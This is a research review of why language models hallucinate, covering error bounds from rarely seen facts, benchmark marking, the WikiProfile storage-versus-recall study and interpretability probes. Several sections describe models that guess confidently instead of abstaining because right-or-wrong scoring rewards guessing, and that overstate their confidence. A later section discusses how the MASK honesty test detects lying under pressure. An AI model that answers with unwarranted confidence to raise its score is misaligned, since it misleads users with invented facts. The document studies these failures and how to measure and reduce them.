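Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns they can learn from examples. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training data, but a private person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the number of missing birthdays. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species the birdwatcher hasn't seen yet.

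Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the data do not contain. A model that always answers will guess right once in 365 attempts, so its error rate will be about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, even if it perfectly remembers everything it has read. The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

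err ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements whose subject appears once, w is the number of wrong answers to each question (364), and N is the number of training statements. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.0% for 100 million statements but 7.7% for a million. The usual summary, that the error rate is at least 20% if 20% of facts appear once, is therefore an approximation for very large collections.

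Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They also showed that the minimum error rate they proved could not be much higher, because an algorithm that memorizes every fact it reads and sometimes picks an unseen statement at random is calibrated and makes errors at about that rate.

The errors in the calculation concern people the model has never read about. The calculation uses facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many such people there are, and it does not show that models forget those facts. By the definitions used here, these are not recall errors, because the answer was not in the training data. They are closer to prediction errors, although no amount of reasoning could produce the right date. Models also make recall errors, which add to these. The WikiProfile study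 finds that models often store rare facts but struggle to recall them.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false statements could stay below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose.

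They then trained small neural networks on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut one network's false statements by roughly 40%, apparently because it became overconfident about familiar facts and stated fewer new ones. But late repetition made two other networks worse, and early repetition improved them by only 8 to 10%. The results support the direction of the effect the theory predicts, but tests on small networks and artificial biographies give little evidence of its size in a modern chatbot.

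### Models too poor to capture a rule

Arbitrary facts are only one of the sources of error that Kalai and colleagues list:

| Source of error | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary fact | A private person's birthday | Looking it up, or abstaining |
| Poor model | Counting the letters in a word | A model that can apply the rule |
| Computational hardness | Decrypting a message without the key | Abstaining |
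| Unfamiliar kind of question | Whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead | Practice on unusual questions |
| Falsehoods in the training data | A conspiracy theory | Better data or later correction |

A poor model makes mistakes about things that do follow a pattern. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in "out of". If the two are equally common, it will fail to produce the correct "her mind" or "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

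DeepSeek-V3 had a similar problem counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. Models receive words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D, so V3 needed a better procedure rather than more knowledge.

This is much closer to bad forecasting, since neither requires a faulty memory. Forecasts also involve chance, which the theory does not treat separately. Under the theory, next week's lottery numbers and an unlisted birthday are both arbitrary facts, even though the lottery numbers have not been drawn yet.

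The two sources are not always easy to tell apart. Titles of books and articles tend to appear in many places, so few of them should be facts seen once, yet models have often invented references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that poor models may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

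The 2023 version of the theory implies that a model's new predictions are almost always false. It assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) changes this assumption by adding a "frontier" of candidate statements that the data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If the frontier candidates a model proposes have an average chance γ of being true, the model can expect γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood among them. At γ = 0.2, that is one discovery for every four falsehoods.

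The team trained two models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, then tested them on materials added to a database after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. The models found more of the new materials when this share was higher, even when the total number of combinations stayed the same. When the team tested one model on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, both discoveries and false proposals increased as the share rose.

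So the same feature of the data can lead a model to invent more facts and to make more correct predictions. When the researchers went through the training data three or five times instead of once, the benefit for prediction disappeared. Miao and Kearns had found that repetition reduced false statements, so a remedy for invented facts might make a model worse at prediction. The experiments differ too much to establish this, because Miao and Kearns repeated a small part of the data and the other researchers repeated all of it.

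### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and accurate, and this reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the remaining hallucinations persist partly because of how most tests are marked. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Even a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining.

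Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors. A model that abstains more may score better on a specialist hallucination test but worse on all the other benchmarks.

The *Nature* version shows the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers asked the questions normally, then again with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

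| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, normal question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, normal question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the normal questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy despite giving almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. GPT-5-mini's error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7% with the note, even though the note could not have changed what the model had stored. A raw error rate therefore depends heavily on how often a model guesses, as well as on its memory.

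### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to make the marking match. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a 75% threshold the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

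p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

At 60% confidence, answering scores −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 90% it averages 0.6 points, and at exactly 75% it averages 0, the same as abstaining. The penalty would be 1 point for a 50% threshold and 9 points for a 90% threshold.

Examiners have long taken off marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues' new suggestion is to state the penalty in each question and to use it in the mainstream benchmarks, where developers have most to gain or lose. Without a stated penalty, the marking could be unfair to both cautious and bold models.

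Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, from 49% to 42% in GPT-5's case, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models' scores also rose.

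That experiment changed the prompts and the marking but not the models' training, so it supports the claim about incentives only indirectly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

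### Forecasting tests already reward doubt

A forecaster graded by the Brier score has no reason to bluff, because stating their true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to a governor's re-election. If it reports 60%, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it reports 100%, the expected penalty rises to 0.40. Right-or-wrong marking would reward it for naming the governor as the winner and give it no credit for expressing uncertainty.

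Threshold scoring falls between the two. At a 75% threshold, it distinguishes a model that is 60% sure from one that is 90% sure, but treats 80% and 99% alike. The Brier score also distinguishes 80% from 99%, and doesn't require the model to abstain.

The Brier score doesn't always suit factual tests, however, because the examiner chooses the event in a typical forecasting question, while the model chooses the answer in an open factual question. A model could say that Kalai was born on 1 January, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect Brier score when the date proves wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to this measure, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem because the examiner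 chooses the event. Asked whether Kalai was born before July, a model with no information should say about 50%.

Some of the apparent difference between remembering and forecasting may therefore come from how answers are scored. To find out how much, researchers could ask a model yes-or-no questions about obscure past facts and about future events, and score each set both as right or wrong and with the Brier score. If the model guesses confidently on both sets under right-or-wrong scoring and gives sensible probabilities on both under the Brier score, the scoring explains most of the difference. If it stays overconfident about the past while its forecasts are well calibrated, or the reverse, something else must explain the difference.

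GPT-5-mini's results show that instructions about marking can change behaviour a great deal, but they can't fully explain why models guess. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four of the larger models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They still answered too often despite the stated penalties, which suggests that they overestimated their chances of being right. Earlier training may have contributed, since GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

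### Errors despite the right facts

A model can also get a question wrong even when it can recall everything it needs. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. The researchers separately asked them whether that fact applied to each scientist.

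Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, chose wrongly on 23.9% of the 2,925 questions. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across all models and settings, the model had answered both separate questions wrongly in at most 5.5% of errors. When the researchers put the scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings produced no errors.

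Missing facts and the marking don't explain these errors well. Although the questions forced a choice, a model that used what it could recall would not have needed to guess. The same team also asked about everyday decisions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models said to walk, which would leave the car at home. Error rates on 500 practical questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, although each question contained the information needed to answer it.

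Kalai and colleagues could reply that these are the errors of a poor model, since their general bound covers mistakes of any kind. This is fair, but the theory is then less informative, because the bound does not identify the rule that the model failed to apply. Hu and colleagues propose that associations common in the training data outweigh rarer but correct ones. Fame alone can't be the reason, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. They suspect more specific associations, such as between a scientist and a prize, but could not inspect the training data to check. Their tests leave out open-ended invention and failures to abstain, which the statistical theory mainly addresses, so the two explanations are compatible.

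Threshold scoring has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely tell a chatbot how serious a wrong answer would be, so a model could learn to abstain in tests that state a penalty and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. A useful hedge, such as "probably in the 1970s", also doesn't fit any of the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know".

Benchmarks so far use the idea only in part. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than plain accuracy, but they also propose stating the penalty in the prompt. Developers often use plain accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA, though its designers intended otherwise.

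## Stored but not recalled: the WikiProfile study

A model can get a recorded fact wrong because it never stored the fact (an encoding failure) or because it stored the fact but didn't produce it when asked (a recall failure). Both are memory errors, since the answer was in the training data. Encoding failures call for more data or a larger model, while recall failures call for better use of what the model has already stored.

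Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tell them apart in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with a method they call knowledge profiling. The researchers, from Google and the Technion in Israel, built a benchmark named WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI.

### One fact, ten questions

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson founded the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group, Friends Again.

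Two of the ten questions test whether a model has stored this fact. In one, the model receives the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and must continue it. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. The model must answer both without reasoning first, because reasoning might let it work out a fact it had never stored.

Four more questions test recall, and the model answers them without seeing the article. Two ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and the other in more casual wording. The other two reverse this, naming Paterson and asking for the band. The last four questions test recognition by turning the recall questions into multiple choice. For the bassist, the options are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr.

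Each model answers every question eight times, and another model marks the answers. The score is the fraction of answers that are right, ignoring vague replies. If a model names Paterson five times, names somebody else twice and gives one vague reply, it scores 5/7, or 0.71. A score above 0.5 is a pass. The study counts a fact as stored if the model passes at least one of the two storage tests, and as known only if the model passes all four recall questions.

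A model that completes the article with Paterson's name but names James Grant when asked directly has stored the fact without recalling it. The fact's profile is "recall with thinking" if the model passes all four recall questions once it can reason, and "recall failure" if it still fails. The table gives all five profiles for four of the models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 3 27B |
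|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: stored, and known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking: stored, but known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 20.3% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure: stored, but not known even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 19.0% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure: neither stored nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding: not stored, but known with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

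Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had stored 95%. Without reasoning, Gemini had stored but could not recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 had stored but could not recall 34%. With reasoning, these failures fell to 11% for Gemini and 12% for GPT-5.

Scale mainly increases how much a model stores. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), Google's August summary of the work, concludes that future gains in accuracy may depend less on scale and more on helping models use what they have stored.

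### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. It had therefore failed to store about 5.5% of the rare facts, and it had stored another 35% but couldn't recall them directly. Researchers have often attributed errors about rare facts to limited storage capacity, which could explain only the first group.

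When a large model fails to recall a fact that is on Wikipedia, it has usually learned the fact. Failure to learn is a better explanation for small models, where the gap in storage between rare and popular facts was much wider.

The result doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts seen once, because that argument concerns facts missing from the training data, and even an obscure Wikipedia page is probably in that data. Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text.

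Reversing a question made recall harder for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the article's direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Earlier research called this the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't get from B back to A. But with multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have difficulty producing it in reverse.

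Multiple choice is rather weak evidence for this, because a model can rule options out. James Grant and Stuart Kerr were in Friends Again, so a model that remembers this can eliminate two of the four options without remembering Paterson. In the reversed version, one of the options is Friends Again, which already appears in the question as a different band.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a similar split between recognition and recall. Training a model further on a specialized subject cut its score on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. But those benchmarks cover different facts, so the comparison doesn't show that the model could still recognize the answers it no longer gave.

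### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning helps mostly with facts that a model has stored. GPT-5 had stored 33.7% of the facts but could not recall them directly, and reasoning recovered 64% of these. It had not stored another 4.8%, and reasoning produced the right answer for only 17% of those. Across the models trained to reason, the recovery rates were 40 to 65% for stored facts and 5 to 20% for facts they had not stored. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

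Naming a band's bassist doesn't take several steps, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. It may help just by making the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. That may explain the results for most of the Gemma models, which weren't trained to reason and became less consistent when told to think step by step. Variety alone can't explain the results for the models that were trained to reason, because they gave the right answer more consistently when they reasoned.

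Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two other causes in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

The other is that related facts help the model recall the missing one. Without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When it could reason, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model its own list without the entry that contained the answer, and it still named Birendra. When they replaced the list with meaningless filler, it named the seventh king.

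When a model recalls facts on the way to an answer, a false one can also lead it to a wrong answer. On the hard questions, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts in which every recalled fact was true, but in only 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. On another set of questions, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 32.2%. Part of the gap arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

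Models don't necessarily retrieve stored facts well without help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't by default reason in the way that best aids recall, but can learn to do so better. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found that reasoning models recall more facts than versions of the same models without reasoning training. Prompts that led the untrained versions through a subject step by step closed most of the gap, so those versions must already have stored much of the missing knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can make a model reliably recall an answer it used to produce only occasionally, without teaching it new facts.

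### How good is the evidence that a fact was stored?

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring rule. A model has to pass at least one of two tests to show storage, but four out of four to show recall. If all the tests were equally hard and a model passed each with an independent probability of 80%, it would seem to have stored 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts but to recall only 0.8⁴ = 41% of them.

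Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is smaller than this. Under the full rule, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of the facts it had stored. Counting only the two questions in the article's direction, it recalled 83%. About half of the shortfall therefore comes from requiring the reversed answers too, but the remaining 17% is still a substantial recall problem.

A model might also complete an article by guessing. The text before Paterson's name gives the band's city, its year of formation and the other members. That is not enough to guess the bassist's name, but similar clues could give away a place or a date. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. They found that the best models had stored nearly all the facts even when a pass required a score above 0.99, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation, though a model could still make the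 same well-informed guess every time. The smallest Gemma model had stored only 14% of the facts by this test, so a weak model can guess few of them from the passages. A stronger model may be able to guess more. Running the storage tests on articles about events after each model's knowledge cutoff would show how many it can complete without having read them.

Research on memorization offers some reassurance. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%, so most of the completions had probably come from near-copies. For WikiProfile, it doesn't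 matter whether the model learned about Paterson from an exact copy or a near-copy. However, the model in this study had to reproduce 25 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly, which is much harder to do by guessing than producing one name.

The study's reliance on Wikipedia is a more serious limitation. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training data, so 95 to 98% is probably close to a best case. The figure for local news, company records or specialist manuals could be far lower, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sources.

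Stronger evidence that a model can store a fact but fail to recall it comes from an experiment that controlled what the models read. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy first saw a set of capitals only in plain statements, while the other saw the same capitals in five formats, including questions and commands. Both then received the same training on new capitals, all in plain statements of the form "The capital of X is Y."

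Both models could complete such statements about the new capitals more than 99% of the time. Neither had seen the list format "- Capital of X:" in training. Given that prompt, the copy trained only on statements never produced the right capital, while the other did so for 97.7% of the facts. As far as the researchers could measure, the two had learned the new facts equally well but differed in how they could recall them. Large commercial models have seen questions in many formats, which may be why rewording didn't significantly change overall scores on WikiProfile.

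### Answers on the tip of the tongue

People sometimes can't produce a word they know. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for something similar in language models. A model computes its answer in a series of layers, and the last layer gives every possible next token a score. Ruscio and Thompson tested whether the right answer was detectable in the middle layers when the model gave a different one.

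The researchers asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 simple factual questions. For each wrong answer, they compared the first token of the right answer with up to eight decoys, which were the right answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about where somebody was born, for example, the decoys were other people's birthplaces. The right answer counted as readable if it scored higher than every decoy.

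The result depended on the reading method. The simplest method, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last, found a readable answer in 23 to 42% of failures, depending on the model. A probe trained for the task found one in 27 to 31%. A control probe trained on random labels found one in 10 to 15%, about the rate expected from picking one of nine candidates at random, so about half of the trained probe's successes may be chance. The three methods the researchers tried agreed on only 10 to 16% of failures.

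Ruscio and Thompson then raised the right answer's score at the last layer to a level typical of the model's correct answers. This made the first token correct in 83 to 92% of failures, but the full answer correct in only 30 to 38%. The researchers had to know the right token to raise its score, so the result doesn't show that the model knew the answers. Readable answers were no easier to recover than unreadable ones, and in matched pairs they tended to be harder. Raising the score apparently works about as well whether or not there is any sign of the fact inside the model.

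The models were small, the questions came from a single dataset, and the researchers warn that a readable answer "should not be interpreted as a belief state". They also withdrew a conclusion from an earlier version, in which they had processed the model's final state incorrectly.

In another paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer, a kind of hint that also helps people recall words. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of those corrections may be guesses, though, since someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P could guess Paris without remembering it.

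To separate memory from guessing, they also gave four of the models a false start of the same type that the model had considered about as likely as the right one, such as L for London. The models continued the right start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore recognized some right answers that they hadn't been able to start, but the hint itself probably accounts for many of the corrections. WikiProfile has no comparable control for the hints in its passages.

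### Failed recall in an honesty test

A model that completes the article with Paterson's name but answers "James Grant" when asked directly has the right name stored. If it names Grant every time and has nothing to gain from doing so, it isn't lying. By the working definition of belief, it believes that the bassist was Grant.

This is a problem for MASK, because the prompt that applies the pressure also changes the wording and the context, and either change might affect recall. If the model names Paterson in the neutral conversation but can't retrieve the name while playing a music journalist, MASK records a lie. A half-written article in the pressure prompt might also help the model recall a name it couldn't retrieve in the neutral conversation, and its true statement would then contradict its neutral answer. As with forecasts, using a neutral conversation that differs from the pressure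 prompt only in lacking the incentive would avoid both mistakes.

The neutral and pressured conversations also need the same reasoning setting. GPT-5 recalled 21.5% of the WikiProfile facts only when it could reason. If it could reason in the neutral conversation but not in the pressured one, some failures to recall a fact would look like lies.

Repeating a question is not enough to establish what a model knows, because the model can give the same wrong answer every time and still get the reversed question right. Small changes in layout can also change the answer. Ruscio and Thompson found that each model answered between 18 and 45 of the 500 questions (4 to 9%) correctly in one layout and wrongly in another. That is enough to affect a comparison between two models with similar lying rates.

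Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose a standard of honesty under which a model's stated confidence should match the consistency of its answers. When it says it is confident, it should be likely to give the same answer if asked again, and when it says it is unsure, it should be likely to give a conflicting one. A confident error that meets this standard is an honest mistake. If a model names Grant in all eight attempts and says it is sure, it has described its own behaviour accurately. But the standard covers only repetitions of the same question. The user may reasonably take "I'm sure" to mean that the model would also answer consistently if asked a different question about the same fact, and on WikiProfile it often would not.

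### Where recall becomes prediction

The rarest profile in the table, "inference without encoding", covers facts for which a model failed both storage tests but reached the right answer by reasoning. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at a club called the Boardwalk. A model that hasn't stored this fact may still have stored that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club where new bands played, and it can infer the right answer from these.

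To predict where a new Manchester band will play next year, a model would likewise combine remembered facts about the city and its clubs to find the most likely venue. So if the Oasis gig was missing from the training data, a wrong guess about it is also a prediction error, even though the gig has already happened.

Such answers made up only 0.3% of the total for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.2% for GPT-5-mini. That probably understates how common they are in ordinary use, because the benchmark's designers excluded facts that were easy to guess, and the best models had left very few facts unstored. Models may also have inferred some of the facts counted as recalled with thinking, since a model can work out a fact even when it has stored it. Calderon and colleagues consider retrieval the simpler explanation, since reasoning recovers stored facts far more often than unstored ones. But they acknowledge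 that inference would produce some of the same difference, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

The answer "the Boardwalk" looks the same whether the model remembered it or inferred it. A test could distinguish the two by using facts for which the obvious inference is wrong, such as that a Manchester band played its first gig in Leeds. A model that remembers the gig will say Leeds, while one that infers the answer will name a club in Manchester. If it names the wrong club as confidently as it states facts it has stored, users can't tell from its confidence that it predicted the answer rather than remembered it.

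## What happens inside a model that invents a fact

A confident wrong answer can read exactly like a right one, so researchers have looked for differences in the activations that produce them. They best understand how models complete short sentences with one fact missing, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The right continuation is Honolulu, but a model might say Chicago, where Obama lived for many years.

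### How a model gets to Honolulu

A model represents each token of the sentence as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates in two ways. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the sentence to later ones, and blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final position, here the word "of", to choose the next token.

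*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the path of a correct answer in three steps, following earlier work by Mor Geva and colleagues. In the early layers, the model adds information to the numbers at the name, so that they represent facts about Obama as well as the words "Barack Obama". In the middle layers, attention heads carry this information to the final position. The upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence, here a birthplace, and Honolulu gets the highest score.

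Researchers check whether an answer depends on this path by interfering with it. For example, they can block attention from the final position to the name and compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after. A large change means the model was using information from the name. If the probabilities barely change, the model would have given much the same answer about any other person.

Cheang and colleagues illustrate the second case with the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that has stored nothing about Brenda Johnston has no information to add to the name in its early layers, so it may continue with "Portland" simply because that is a plausible city. When a model says that Obama was born in Chicago, its early and middle layers have worked correctly, but it then extracts the wrong one of Obama's cities.

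### Recognizing a name

A model also computes whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if a model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

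Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them worked for all four types of entity and appeared in the middle layers. One "unknown" feature was active on a made-up player, Wilson Brown, on the film "20 Angry Men" and even on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, answered questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to this feature's direction. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously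 declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly on average.

The added signals were about twice as large as the activations they modified, so adding them shows what the features can do more clearly than how much they normally contribute. Removing the direction is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses it. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

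The same features also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that retrieve attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced these heads' attention even to a known name, which disrupted the middle step in recalling Honolulu.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) summarizes these results together with later ones on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models decline to answer by default, and recognizing a name suppresses that default. On this account, a model can invent a fact when it recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact or cannot retrieve it.

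This mechanism could cause errors in predictions. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, and the "unknown" features were active more often on them, as expected. But a new song has an unfamiliar title. The sentence "Next year Barack Obama will give a speech in the city of" contains a very familiar name, yet the model cannot have read the answer. If recognizing the name is enough to suppress abstention, it should do so here just as it does for the birthplace. The researchers did not test such sentences.

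They did find another feature, in the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose activity before an answer helped predict whether the answer would be wrong (AUROC 0.73). In ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that investigators are still looking for the cause of a fire. One of the texts that activates it most strongly describes a forthcoming test of a video game on platforms yet to be announced. This weakly suggests that a single signal of doubt might cover both facts the model has forgotten and facts that aren't yet settled, but the evidence comes from text the model was reading, not from its own forecasts.

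### Why "Chicago" looks like recall

If a model recalls "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace by the same path as it would recall "Honolulu", a probe may be unable to tell the false answer from the true one. Cheang and colleagues tested this on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, giving each 12,293 unfinished sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They use Obama's birthplace only as an illustration. They left questions about places out of the test because a model can answer them correctly at different levels of detail.

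They then sorted the false answers by how much each depended on the name. For every answer, they blocked attention to the name and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because it drew on something the model had learned about the person. They called the rest "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's totals were similar.

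This test for an associated error is strict. Many correct answers must fall below the average shift for correct answers, and some "unassociated" errors probably depend on the name about as much as those answers do. The 16% of Llama's errors that count as associated may be an underestimate.

The researchers trained probes on three kinds of internal activity and also tried two simpler signals, the probability the model assigned to its answer and the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

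| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the range was 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed produced the same pattern, with about 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

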